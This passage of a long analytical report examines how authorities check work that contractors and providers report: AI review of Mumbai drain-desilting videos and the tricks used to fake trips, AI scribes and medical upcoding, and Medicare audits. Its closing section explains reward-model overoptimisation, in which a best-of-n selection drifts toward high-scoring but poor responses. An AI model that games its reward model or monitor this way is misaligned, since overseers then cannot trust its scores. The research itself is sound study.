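Contractors could fake a trip by filming or uploading the footage away from the work site. In one western suburb, the records showed 97 vehicles loading silt within 20 by 20 metres. Bangar told ThePrint that contractors had shot the video at a different location and uploaded it from elsewhere. The clustering alone does not prove this, since lorries may queue at the one spot where an excavator can reach the drain. Bangar later said that "engineers/contractors" had uploaded footage from their offices. If some of these engineers worked for the city, they were helping to fake work that they were responsible for checking.

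The city responded by comparing the coordinates with the geofences. A contractor can get around this by sending someone to the drain with two phones and using one to film an old video playing on the other. The new file has the correct time and place but shows work from another day. According to The Mainstream, the system identified some of these replays from shadows and lighting that didn't match.

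A replay filmed at a similar time of day in similar weather might still pass. The city could make replays harder by sending each crew a random number in the morning and requiring someone to chalk it on the lorry before filming. An old video wouldn't contain the number, and although contractors could still edit it in, that takes more skill than filming a phone.

Officials also spoke of "ghost" images, but it is unclear how many were attempts to deceive. Bangar described them to ThePrint as fakes, while the November document lists ghost imaging as an image-quality problem. If the term includes blurred or doubled pictures, some contractors may have lost money because of poor phone cameras.

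### Too many trips and the wrong kind of load

In another part of the city, the system flagged 90 trips for a 200-metre stretch of drain, and officials sent the contractor a notice. Whether 90 is too many depends on the size of the drain:

trips needed = length × width × depth of silt × density ÷ load per lorry

By October 2025, the city had counted 890,000 tonnes of silt in 48,000 trips, or about 18.5 tonnes a trip. If the drain was 5 metres wide, with half a metre of silt weighing 1.5 tonnes per cubic metre, it held 750 tonnes and needed about 41 trips. Ninety trips would imply more than a metre of silt. But if the drain was 10 metres wide, 90 trips would be about right. The check depends on accurate measurements of width and depth, and city staff measured the depth by hand.

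The system also flagged trips with suspiciously little time between the video of the empty lorry and the video of the full one. Contractors who know about this check can easily evade it by having drivers wait before filming again.

Besides faking trips, contractors can overcharge by adding construction debris to real loads to make them heavier. According to a city statement quoted by Parab-Pandit (2025) in *Mumbai News*, one such case began with a complaint from someone who had filmed the lorry and its number plate. Staff traced the contractor and then used AI to examine the same lorry's other trips, which also contained debris. The city rejected the contractor's explanations, blacklisted the company for three years and asked the police to open a case.

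ThePrint and The Mainstream give AI more of the credit for this discovery than the city does. In the city's account, a person noticed the debris first, and the AI then helped establish how far the fraud went. That is still valuable, because searching thousands of videos for one lorry by hand would be tedious. But the case provides little evidence of how often the system would notice debris without a tip.

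Bangar suggested training the system to detect dust clouds, because dry debris gives off dust when it moves. Wetting the debris or covering it with silt might defeat this. In April 2026 a city councillor, Saeeda Khan, alleged that contractors' workers on the Mithi were dumping debris on the riverbank and covering it with silt before taking it to be weighed. The Free Press Journal reports that she presented photographs and video of the debris. The chairman of the city's standing committee ordered an inquiry.

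If the allegation is true, a camera above the lorry would show silt and the scale would give the correct weight, but the city would still pay for rubble. The load is easier to check at the dumping ground, where it falls out and the layers separate. The November document calls for AI that can identify the material there and approve the trip only if the material is the right kind.

### What the withheld money measures

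Published counts of suspicious trips in 2025 differ widely. Lokmat Times' *Mumbai* (2025) reports that a state minister's office announced on 9 May that AI had found discrepancies in about 17,000 of 40,000 trips. ThePrint mentions anomalies in 1,200 trips that season, for which the city expected to collect Rs 4 crore in fines.

The two counts probably use different definitions. The minister's figure included overstated volumes of silt and understated ones, which would cost the contractor money. The smaller figure may contain only the trips the city was prepared to penalise. If the 1,200 were what remained of the 17,000 after review, officials had dropped 93 per cent of the flags, but neither account describes this.

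Virani (2025) reported in *AI helps BMC detect gaps in desilting, save ₹13 crore* that the city had withheld more than Rs 13 crore by late July. The Mainstream puts spending on the work at around Rs 238 crore, so the withheld pay equalled about 5.5 per cent of spending. By comparison, deductions at English PFI hospitals came to 0.2 per cent of costs in 2008–09. Bhujbal's April 2026 report puts the amount withheld in 2025 at about Rs 15 crore. The report doesn't explain the extra Rs 2 crore, which may come from cleaning later in the year.

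Rs 13 crore would pay for about 2,600 trips at the average cost of roughly Rs 50,000 per trip. This is approximate because the spending and trip figures cover slightly different periods.

None of these sums is an estimate of fraud. Bangar said the most common violation was failing to upload the photographs and videos, which he called "an open and shut case". A contractor who claims a trip without evidence may have invented it, but the crew may also have done the work and forgotten to film it, or had no phone signal. If the work was done, the city had a lorryload of silt removed without paying for it, and counted the unpaid bill as money saved by AI.

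The published totals don't separate missing footage from replayed videos, false locations or debris. Separating them would help the city choose a remedy, because reminders and better phones would reduce missing uploads but wouldn't stop anyone from replaying a video.

Withholding the pay for a fake trip is also a weak deterrent by itself. Suppose that a trip pays Rs 50,000, costs Rs 40,000 to do properly and costs Rs 5,000 to fake. An honest trip earns the contractor Rs 10,000. If the city detects a share d of the fakes and only withholds the pay, a fake trip earns on average

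(1 − d) × 50,000 − 5,000

Faking is therefore more profitable unless the city detects at least 70 per cent of fakes. If the city also fined contractors Rs 50,000 for each one, detecting 35 per cent would be enough. Blacklisting costs a contractor far more than a fine or an unpaid trip, so a few blacklistings might deter more fraud than withholding payment for thousands of trips.

### The smaller total in 2026

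In June 2026 the city announced fines of more than Rs 9.25 crore for that season. The Free Press Journal attributes Rs 8.99 crore of this to deficiencies that AI detected, but its figures for the different kinds of drain add up to only Rs 7.51 crore. The discrepancy is probably due to a misprint in the fines for the Mithi, which the newspaper gives as Rs 1.48 lakh. A lakh is a hundredth of a crore, and if the figure should be Rs 1.48 crore, the fines add up to almost exactly Rs 8.99 crore.

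| Fines, in crore rupees | As printed | With the Mithi figure in crore |
|---|---|---|
| Major drains | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Minor drains | 6.11 | 6.11 |
| Mithi river | 0.01 | 1.48 |
| Sum | 7.51 | 8.98 |
| Reported total | 8.99 | 8.99 |

The remaining Rs 26.46 lakh came from penalties of Rs 1,000 for each "faulty inspection round", which implies 2,646 such rounds. Bangar said the main reasons for penalties were failures to verify sites and to upload videos, so missing evidence was still a common problem in the second year.

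The Rs 9.25 crore of 2026 isn't directly comparable with the Rs 13 crore or Rs 15 crore of 2025, so the lower figure doesn't show that contractors had become more honest, although Bangar had said in the first season that the system was making them "very aware and cautious". The earlier sums were pay that the city withheld for unverified trips, while the officials called the 2026 sum a fine. Mid-Day (2026) reports that the fines covered violations of contract conditions, and its keywords for the story include shortages of staff and machinery and missing safety gear, which has nothing to do with faking trips.

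The 2026 total also covers a shorter season. The city announced it on 13 June, about six weeks earlier in the year than the Rs 13 crore figure, and full-scale cleaning started on 4 April, compared with 25 March in 2025. There was also less work on the Mithi to penalise. Bhujbal's *Finally, BMC Gets Bidders For Mithi River Desilting* (2026) reports bids of Rs 29.5 crore, nearly 40 per cent below the previous year's, and councillors complained of a 40 per cent cut in the desilting itself. Bhujbal's *BMC Begins Premonsoon Desilting; BJP Corporator Seeks White Paper On Mithi River* (2026) reports that two eastern wards still had no contractor in March after the blacklistings.

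Even in identical seasons, total rejections could fall while the amount of deception stayed the same. Suppose the city rejects 2,000 trips for missing footage and 600 for fake footage one year, then 1,000 and 600 the next. The total falls by 38 per cent, but only because more crews remember to film.

The number of detected fakes is also ambiguous, because it can fall when contractors cheat less or when they get better at avoiding detection. The city said it had trained its model better for 2026. A better model should have caught more fakes if contractors had carried on as before, so a real fall in detected fakes would mean that they had changed their behaviour in one of these two ways.

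The city could find out which by having staff submit fake trips. If they submitted 100 and the system caught 60, then 600 detected fakes from contractors would suggest that contractors had submitted about 1,000. The estimate would be too low if contractors had more practice at faking trips than staff did, which seems likely after two seasons.

### Claims of clogged drains

On 6 June 2026, the city reported that contractors had completed 108.63 per cent of the desilting work on major drains, 109.83 per cent on minor drains and 77.75 per cent on the Mithi (Dodmani, 2026, *BMC Accelerates Desilting Work Ahead Of Monsoon’s Arrival With 108% Work Completion*). Since two of these figures exceed 100 per cent, the percentages presumably compare the silt removed with a planned quantity. If so, contractors could raise them by mixing debris into the silt.

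A week later the Maharashtra Navnirman Sena, a regional political party, published photographs that it said showed drains still full of silt in Dharavi, Kurla and several other areas. Its group leader, Yashwant Killedar, also accused the city of staging inspections. He alleged that contractors learned in advance when ruling-party leaders would visit a drain, and cleaned it temporarily.

The city replied that its AI system analysed compulsory photographs, video and CCTV footage, and that the city was deducting fines from the contractors' payments. Bangar said that AI and on-site inspections had exposed lapses. This is a reasonable defence of the city's willingness to penalise contractors, but it doesn't answer the claim about silt in particular drains, because a contractor can be fined for missing videos whether or not the drains are clean.

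Some of the criticism came from the ruling side, not only from a rival party with obvious reasons to embarrass the city. Pudhari News' *Mumbai Waterlogging* (2026) reports that Ganesh Khankar, the leader of the house in the city council, rejected the claim of 100 per cent cleaning. He said that large amounts of silt remained in major drains and in four rivers, and called for an outside body to make immediate spot checks in every ward.

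In May, members of the standing committee found silt and garbage in a drain near Govandi station. Officials told them that contractors had cleaned it only a few days earlier, the Free Press Journal reports. The officials may have been right, because people throw rubbish into Mumbai's drains all year. A photograph of a blocked drain doesn't show whether the contractor failed to clean it or it filled up again, unless there is also a reliable photograph from just after the reported cleaning. Contractors' own videos were supposed to provide this evidence, but they are less convincing because some contractors have replayed old footage.

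Parab-Pandit reports in *Mumbai BMC To Install ₹300 Crore Steel Nets Over Nullahs* that complaints continued after the monsoon, with councillors accusing the city in November 2026 of turning drain cleaning into a paperwork exercise. One named three places where the work was incomplete. Bangar answered with a plan for Rs 300 crore of steel nets to keep garbage out, which he said would nearly halve spending on desilting. The nets may well be a good idea, but they wouldn't show whether contractors had done the cleaning the city had already paid for.

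### Looking for an independent measure

Residents' complaints come from people who don't work for the city or the contractors. *Status of Civic Services, Environment, and Climate Issues in Mumbai*, by the Praja Foundation, a group that monitors local government, counts 7,595 complaints about blocked drainage in 2024 and 7,647 in 2025, the first year of the AI system. The number hardly changed, but it had fallen by 31 per cent from 2023 to 2024, before the system existed, so ordinary variation could easily hide a modest effect. The category also seems to include sewers, which the desilting contracts may not cover.

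Flooding isn't a much better measure, because heavy rain could flood a street even if the contractor had removed every tonne it billed for. A downpour on 26 May 2025 exposed 80 new places where water collected, according to a report in the Free Press Journal's *Mumbai News*. By March 2026 the city's list of such places had grown by 10 per cent to 498 (Parab-Pandit, 2026, *BMC Boosts Dewatering Pumps To 547, Mithi River Desilting Pending*). Parts of the city flooded again in the 2026 monsoon. But concrete now covers much of the ground that used to absorb rain, and the drains can't empty into the sea at high tide (Suryawanshi, 2026, *Why Mumbai floods every monsoon*). The original drainage system could handle only 25 millimetres of rain an hour.

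The neighbouring city of Thane fined seven contractors a total of Rs 28.32 lakh in July 2026, after widespread waterlogging and inspections that found incomplete work, according to Sayyed (2026), in *Thane Municipal Corporation Fines 7 Contractors ₹28.32 Lakh For Negligence*. Contractors can't hide a flooded street by replaying an old video. But a fine based on flooding alone would also punish them for flooding caused by high tides and other people's rubbish, and it would come only after residents' homes had flooded.

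The most useful measurement would be the depth of silt just before and just after cleaning, taken by an inspector whom neither the contractor nor the city's drain engineers had chosen. The inspector could visit a random sample of drains, including many where the AI had approved every trip. If the contractors' records implied that they had removed 50,000 tonnes from the sampled drains, but the change in depth accounted for only 35,000, the city would know that about 30 per cent of the billed weight wasn't silt from those drains, even if every video looked genuine. The inspector would have to arrive within a day or so of the cleaning, before new silt and rubbish distorted the result.

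Such a survey would also provide reliable labels for retraining the AI system.

As well as using software, the city has required engineers to attend the work since 2025, and it again ordered strict attendance in April 2026, according to the Free Press Journal. Unlike a camera, an engineer can look under a layer of silt. However, police have investigated city staff as well as a contractor over alleged fraud on the Mithi, so it would be safer for one engineer to supervise work on a drain and another to certify the result.

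### An attendance app that officials ran

India's rural employment programme had similar trouble with photographs, although public officials ran it and no contractor's profit was at stake. The programme paid villagers for work such as digging ponds. To prove attendance, supervisors photographed the workers at the site with a mobile app that recorded the time and location.

In July 2025 the Ministry of Rural Development sent the states a circular listing ways people had misused the app. Some had uploaded irrelevant pictures. Others had photographed an existing photograph instead of the workers, which is similar to Mumbai's two-phone trick but with still images. In some cases the number of people in the picture didn't match the number in the attendance record. The ministry brought back human checks, with local officials comparing the pictures with the records.

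This seems to have been more a failure to look at the evidence than a failure to collect it. Rejecting a picture with no workers in it does not require a sophisticated model. Software could have flagged many of these cases, but someone would still have had to act on the flags, which was also the weak point in the randomised trials of attendance devices. Local officials may not be neutral checkers either, if they or their neighbours benefit from the extra wages. Strict checks can also cost honest workers a day's pay when a supervisor's phone has no signal.

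### Photographs of clean trains

AI has also begun to check the work of contractors who clean trains. This looks easier than checking drains, because a camera can show most of what matters about a carriage floor, whereas the silt in a drain lies under water. A contractor could still submit an old photograph, or several photographs of the cleanest carriage as if they showed different ones. A visible carriage number and a random code in each photograph would make both tricks harder.

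Timing is a bigger difficulty, because a toilet that was spotless when the train left may be filthy four hours later, and the contractor may have promised to clean it during the journey. If the AI scores only photographs taken at departure, the contractor has a reason to move cleaners from the train to the station. That would be output distortion even if every photograph were genuine.

Work on trains is easier to check than work on drains because passengers see the result. A railway could ask a random sample of them about the toilets in their carriage and compare the answers with the AI's scores. The railway would have to choose the passengers itself, because a contractor that collected the answers could pick people who had just boarded.

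### Documents in a payment dispute

Contractors can also use AI to produce evidence. In one payment dispute in the United States, a contractor may have generated some of its documents with AI. That suspicion doesn't show that the contractor claimed work it hadn't done. A company might use AI to turn a foreman's rough notes into a report that could be accurate, or to write six months of daily logs that nobody kept at the time.

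Neither a polished style nor software that estimates whether AI wrote a text can show whether the work took place. An authority would do better to ask for the original files and compare them with records that the contractor didn't control, such as a supplier's delivery notes or the site's entry log. If a daily report lists eight people pouring concrete on a day when the supplier delivered none, the discrepancy casts doubt on the report regardless of who or what wrote it.

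Language models make records easier to falsify. The two Serco employees in Cornwall had to alter records one at a time, but a contractor with a language model could produce a complete and consistent set in an afternoon. An authority that bases payment on whether the paperwork is complete would then reward the ability to generate paperwork.

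## Medical billing, where providers and payers both use algorithms

In American health care, doctors now use AI to write the records that support their bills, and insurers use algorithms to reduce those bills. Payment has depended on such records for decades, so economists had measured how providers respond to this long before AI was in use.

Medicare is the federal health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. It pays hospitals, most of them private, by a published formula that bases payment on recorded diagnoses. Through Medicare Advantage, it also pays private insurers to cover people who choose their plans. *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications* (2025), a commentary by the law firm WilmerHale, describes Medicare Advantage as a public-private partnership that covers over half of Medicare's members.

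Medicare is the authority here, and the hospitals and insurers are operators. A PFI operator gains by leaving failures out of its reports, whereas a hospital gains by reporting more diagnoses. This makes auditing easier in one way, because an auditor can check each claimed diagnosis against the medical record, while an unreported fault leaves no entry to check. But the provider writes the medical record, so the check still relies on the provider's own account.

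### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

For a hospital stay, the basic calculation is

payment = base rate × weight of the diagnosis group

The weight reflects how much care patients in the group need on average. According to *Do Hospitals Respond to Changing Incentive Structures?*, a 2007 reform allowed up to three groups for one illness: without complications, with a complication or relevant second illness, and with a major complication or second illness. Suppose the base rate is $7,000, and bowel surgery has a weight of 1.6 without complications and 2.5 with one. The hospital receives $11,200 for the uncomplicated case. If a doctor adds to the record that the patient was anaemic afterwards, and anaemia counts as a complication, the hospital receives $17,500 for the same operation.

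Medicare Advantage insurers receive a monthly base sum for each member, multiplied by a risk score based on the member's age, diagnoses and other characteristics. If the base sum is $1,000 and a new diagnosis raises the score from 1.0 to 1.3, the insurer receives an extra $3,600 a year. Without this adjustment, insurers would have good reason to avoid sick people.

In NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements*, upcoding means switching patients from low-paying to high-paying diagnosis groups. In Medicare Advantage, it means recording additional diagnoses that raise the risk score. Some upcoding is falsification, but economists often use the word for any extra coding caused by payment incentives, even if every diagnosis is accurate.

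### Hospitals after a change in prices

In 1988 Medicare changed the prices for 43 per cent of its hospital admissions. Until then, many illnesses had two payment groups, and a patient went into the better-paid one if they had a complication or were over 69. The reform dropped the age rule, and the gap between the two prices changed more for some illnesses than for others.

*How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (Dafny 2005) used these differences as a natural experiment. Hospitals responded mainly by moving patients into the codes with the largest price increases, and for-profit hospitals did so especially strongly. Sicker patients or generally better record-keeping would not be expected to increase complications most where payment for them had risen most. Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more of these patients, or gave them more or better care. An earlier version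 of the paper estimated the extra payments at $330 million to $425 million a year.

The study is strong evidence that money influenced the codes, but it doesn't show that the codes were false. Some hospitals may have left real complications unrecorded until they were paid more for recording them.

Complete coding also takes staff time. Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin, in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, found that after the 2007 reform, hospitals with electronic records recorded relatively more of the top billing codes than other hospitals did. If software reduced the time needed for complete coding, some of that increase may not be gaming. An AI tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes reduces that time much further, so hospitals would probably record more of the top codes even if they weren't trying to game the system.

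### Private plans and traditional Medicare

*Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) estimated how much private Medicare plans upcode by tracking the average risk score of whole counties as the share of people in private plans changed. When someone switches to a private plan, the county's average health stays the same, so its average risk score should too, unless the plans record diagnoses differently. Comparing the risk scores of people in private plans with those of people in traditional Medicare wouldn't show how much the plans upcode, because healthier people may prefer one or the other.

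Suppose a county's residents would have an average score of 1.00 under traditional Medicare, and private plans add 0.10 to each member's score. The county averages 1.02 with 20 per cent of residents in private plans and 1.04 with 40 per cent. Dividing the 0.02 increase by the 20-percentage-point rise in enrolment gives 0.10, regardless of whether the people who switched were healthy or sick.

Geruso and Layton estimated that private plans gave their members risk scores 6 to 16 per cent higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare, costing the public billions of dollars. UT Austin's *Upcoding Inflates Medicare Costs in Excess of $2 Billion* (2015), a summary of an earlier version of their study, reports that scores were highest where insurers and doctors were most closely integrated, as in physician-owned plans.

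Diagnoses don't affect most payments to providers in traditional Medicare, so doctors there have less reason to list them all. Part of the gap may therefore come from incomplete records in traditional Medicare rather than false ones in the private plans. Medicare would overpay in either case, because it bases the price of each diagnosis on costs in the traditional programme. Suppose doctors there record a lung disease only in patients whose care costs an extra $3,000, while private plans also record mild cases that cost $500. Medicare will pay the plans about $3,000 for each mild case, even though every diagnosis is correct.

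Medicare already reduces plans' scores to offset heavier coding, but a uniform reduction doesn't account for differences in how plans code. After a 10 per cent cut, an average member would have a score of 1.04 in a plan that inflates its scores by 16 per cent, but 0.90 in a plan that doesn't inflate them. Geruso recommended giving less weight to the diagnoses that are easiest to manipulate. Björkegren and colleagues later applied the same principle to their scoring rule in Kenya.

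### What happens when AI writes the notes

An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Doctors bill ordinary visits at one of several levels, with levels 4 and 5 for the most complex, and the note has to justify the level. A fuller note can therefore justify a higher bill.

The most informative data come from a university health system in San Francisco, where doctors could choose whether and when to start using an AI scribe. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) compared the change in billing among 698 doctors who adopted one with the change among 867 who didn't, over 1.2 million visits. They measured billing in relative value units, the points that Medicare's fee schedule gives each service.

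Adopters billed 0.04 more units per visit and 1.81 more per week. At Medicare's 2025 rate of about $32 a unit, these increases are worth $1.30 per visit and $3,044 a year for each doctor. Much of the yearly gain may come from extra visits rather than coding, because adopters also saw 0.8 more patients a week. If an average visit is worth 1.5 units, the extra visits account for 1.2 of the 1.81 additional weekly units.

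Before adoption, billing by the two groups had followed similar trends, which makes the comparison more credible. But doctors who volunteer early may differ from the rest, and the researchers studied only their own health system. Insurers didn't deny more of the adopters' claims, which could mean that the codes were sound or that the notes were good enough to satisfy an insurer. Holmgren and colleagues say further research must establish whether the increase reflects more services, accurate coding or upcoding.

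Figures linked to the companies that sell these tools are larger. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop of insurers, health systems and technology companies, cites a case study of the AI scribe Suki at one health system. Among established patients, level 5 visits rose by 5 per cent and level 4 visits by 7 per cent, bringing in $1,004 a month per provider. This is about four times the San Francisco estimate, but vendors have little reason to publicise customers whose revenue stayed flat.

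Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) collect several similar reports in *Policy brief*. At Texas Oncology, for example, documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit after doctors began using scribes. Dai and colleagues point out that such increases often reflect details that busy doctors used to omit, such as an illness they had treated for years without listing it each time.

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, an insurers' group, estimated that AI-assisted coding by hospitals had raised its members' costs by $942 million through 2025 (Emerson, 2026, *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war*). Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that about 70 per cent of this came from secondary diagnoses, such as anaemia after major bowel surgery, and that the association found no corresponding change in care. The American Hospital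 Association replied that the analysis lacked context. Companies that make the coding tools blame the billing system instead of AI (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

An insurance association benefits from a high cost estimate. It's also hard to attribute the cost to AI from billing data alone, because hospitals don't generally have to disclose which codes an AI tool suggested. Still, Axios' *Future of Health Care* reported that insurers and providers at the PHTI workshop agreed that coding had become more intensive. Their agreement is more persuasive than either side's estimate, since providers gain nothing by admitting it.

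Anaemia shows why the argument is hard to settle. Software can detect it from a single laboratory value. If that value is slightly below normal and the patient recovers without treatment, the diagnosis may be correct even though the hospital has done nothing to earn the extra payment.

### Algorithms that reduce the bill

Insurers have responded by downcoding, or paying a claim at a lower level than the provider billed. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically reducing many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. Other insurers compare a doctor's billing with that of peers who have similar patients, or flag high-level codes that look inconsistent with the notes. According to PHTI, the effect on total costs isn't yet known.

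An insurer that downcodes claims broadly can penalize the wrong providers. Suppose two clinics each see 100 patients with the same needs, and a level 4 visit pays $40 more than a level 3 visit. The clinic without AI bills 30 visits at level 4, and the clinic with AI bills 50. If the insurer downgrades a fifth of level 4 claims from both, the clinic without AI loses $240. The clinic with AI loses $400, but it had gained $800 by billing 20 more visits at level 4, so it is still $400 ahead. Clinics without AI are disproportionately small, rural and independent.

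Comparing doctors with their peers has a similar weakness. Once most peers use a scribe, heavy coding looks normal, and billing by a doctor who still writes brief notes looks unusually low.

The insurer also keeps the money it doesn't pay, as the Mid Essex trust did with its deductions. Several insurers paused or withdrew downcoding policies after doctors opposed them and states scrutinized them. In 2026, legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills to restrict downcoding by AI. A Medicare Advantage insurer may have conflicting interests in the same note, because extra diagnoses raise its income from Medicare while a higher visit level raises what it owes the doctor.

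Medicare has also begun testing the use of algorithms before treatment. Its WISeR programme uses AI to help decide whether traditional Medicare should approve certain services it considers prone to waste. Private insurers have long required such approval, and their record is a reason for caution. In Medicare Advantage, providers or patients appeal 12 per cent of refusals, and 82 per cent of those appeals succeed. People probably appeal the refusals that look most clearly wrong, so the error rate among all refusals is likely to be lower, but the appeals alone don't show by how much.

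### The expanded Medicare Advantage audits

Medicare audits private plans by asking for the medical records behind a sample of members' diagnoses. If the records don't support a diagnosis, the insurer should repay the money. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, had recovered no significant sum since its audit of payments for 2007. Its completed audits for 2011 to 2013 found overpayments of 5 to 8 per cent.

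In May 2025, CMS announced that it would audit all of the roughly 550 eligible plans each year instead of about 60, and sample between 35 and 200 records per plan instead of 35 (CMS, 2025). It planned to use new technology to flag unsupported diagnoses and to increase its staff of medical coders from 40 to about 2,000 by September. It also aimed to finish the audits for 2018 to 2024 by early 2026.

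CMS missed that deadline. It notified insurers of the audits for 2020 on 20 March 2026 and of those for 2021 on 29 May (CMS, 2026). Its *Medicare Advantage (MA) Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) Audit Schedule* lists January 2027 as the start of the audit for 2022. In early 2026 the agency wouldn't tell Healthcare Dive whether it had hired the extra coders. By then, after insurers complained, it had extended their time for submitting records from three months back to five.

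A court ruling did more damage to the plan. CMS's 2023 rule, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage*, had allowed the agency to extrapolate the error rate in a sample to a larger group of members, starting with payments for 2018. The insurer Humana sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down the rule on procedural grounds. The government appealed in November, and the appeal was still pending in late August 2026.

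Extrapolation greatly increases the amount an insurer must repay. Suppose an auditor samples 200 of 50,000 members and finds an average overpayment of $500. Without extrapolation, the insurer repays $100,000. With it, the insurer owes about $25 million, before any allowance for sampling error. If an insurer adds an unsupported diagnosis worth $3,600 to one member's record, then without extrapolation it has a 0.4 per cent chance of having to repay the money, an expected loss of $14.40. Insurers also face other investigations, but repayments limited to the sample would be a very weak deterrent.

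Humana made a serious argument that the agency had ignored an adjustment needed to treat private plans and traditional Medicare alike. Traditional Medicare's records also contain unsupported diagnoses, and Medicare uses those records to calculate how much it pays private plans for each diagnosis. Suppose real diabetics cost an extra $3,000, but a tenth of the people recorded as diabetic in traditional Medicare don't have the disease and cost nothing extra. The formula will then pay $2,700 per diagnosis. If auditors remove every false diagnosis from a private plan's records, the plan receives an extra $2,700 for each diabetic, who costs an extra $3,000.

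CMS has continued auditing under the court's order. Its *Payment Year 2024 Medicare Advantage Contract-Specific RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026), published on 28 August, says the agency will calculate extrapolated overpayments for 2024 but hasn't decided whether to collect them. Insurers have until February 2027 to submit the records.

For these audits, two prediction models rank members by how much an audit is likely to lower their risk scores. The agency samples at random from members whom at least one model ranks in the top quarter nationally. This should find more errors for the same effort, but the resulting error rate will apply only to the members in that group. The models may also become easier to evade, because insurers learn which of their members were sampled. A company with many plans could look for patterns in the selection and shift its doubtful diagnoses to members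 less likely to be chosen.

In *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits* (Ferraina, 2026), the agency said that AI would support its medical coders, and that certified human coders would make every decision that could lead to an overpayment finding.

Other investigators have meanwhile found large errors without waiting for these audits. In September 2026, a federal inspector general reported almost $180 million in overpayments over two years to one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan, according to *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) describes a more blatant case, in which the Justice Department said that a Florida medical group had invented diagnosis codes from 2020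 to 2024, before Humana bought it. If so, the group falsified diagnoses that better record-keeping could not have justified.

### Telling fuller records from gaming

Medicare's audits check whether the medical record supports the diagnosis. This catches invented codes that the record doesn't support, but AI can produce a detailed note for every visit. An auditor who compares the bill with the note is then comparing two documents produced by the same process. Serco's auditors in Cornwall had the same problem.

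Dai and colleagues suggest comparing random audio recordings with the signed notes, which would catch a scribe that invents symptoms. The comparison would be less useful against a tool that prompts the doctor to mention a profitable condition aloud, because the condition would be in the recording too. A second doctor could examine a random sample of patients soon afterwards, without seeing the first diagnosis, but that costs far more than reading charts.

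Reviewers should also look for codes that providers ought to have removed. Suppose software searches 1,000 charts and finds 60 missing diagnoses and 40 that the charts don't support. Correcting both kinds of error would add 20 diagnoses overall. A hospital that adds the 60 but keeps the 40 bills for 40 unsupported diagnoses, even though everything the software added was accurate. If a scribe mainly makes records more complete, it should add diagnoses that don't increase payment about as readily as those that do. An increase concentrated in the profitable codes would resemble what Dafny found after 1988.

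Later health outcomes could show whether the new diagnoses describe real illness. Suppose a clinic used to record heart failure in 100 patients, of whom 20 were hospitalized for it within two years. After adopting AI, it records heart failure in 150. If the extra 50 are as ill as the others, about ten should be hospitalized for it in the same period. If only one is, most of them probably had a very mild form or didn't have heart failure at all.

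Better records could also keep these patients out of hospital by leading to early treatment, so researchers would need to check whether doctors changed their prescriptions or arranged more follow-up visits. In January 2026 the government proposed a related test for payment. Its draft rule would exclude diagnoses with no link to actual care from Medicare Advantage risk scores. Insurers could respond by arranging a brief appointment for each diagnosis, so Medicare would still have to check whether the appointments were useful.

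A randomised trial could separate the effect of note-taking on billing from that of coding advice. A health system could give some doctors a scribe that only writes notes, others the same scribe with coding suggestions, and the rest no scribe until later. If the scribe alone raised billing as much as the version with suggestions, more complete notes would be the more likely explanation. If nearly all the increase came from the suggestions, reviewers would know which diagnoses to check first.

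## Experiments on AI systems trained against learned monitors

Checking AI-written medical notes against later illness can take years. Machine-learning researchers can study gaming much faster, because they can train one AI system to raise its score from a second system, the monitor, and stop at any point to measure whether the work has improved. The system in training corresponds to the operator, and the developer who owns the monitor to the authority.

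### From human judgements to a reward model

Much of what developers want from a language model, such as helpful answers, is hard to write down as a rule, so they collect comparisons instead. The model writes two responses to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. After thousands of these choices, the developers train a second model to give each response a number that predicts which one people will prefer. This second model is the reward model. The usual formula is

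chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance is 73 per cent, and with a two-point lead it is 88 per cent.

Developers can use the scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the developers keep the one with the highest score, leaving the model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, software adjusts the model after each of many batches of scored responses to make high-scoring ones more likely.

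A reward model does no damage if its scores are all too high by the same amount, because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, they still rank every response correctly. The harmful errors are those that favour some kinds of response over others.

### How the highest score can pick the worst response

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses to one prompt, where each response's score is a weighted average of its true quality and an irrelevant feature.

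| Response | How often the model writes it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The third response is the worst but scores highest. It is so rare that a developer who read 20 responses would have a two-in-three chance of never seeing it. Without it, the score looks useful, because it ranks the first response above the second.

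Now suppose the developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Responses generated | Average score of the one kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The first few extra responses help because the developer is then unlikely to be left with only the second kind. Beyond four, extra responses mainly make the third kind more likely to turn up. With 100, the result is much worse than with no selection, although the score has risen throughout. Researchers call this overoptimisation. It can happen without any intention to deceive, since the language model in the example writes exactly what it wrote before.

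### Measuring the peak

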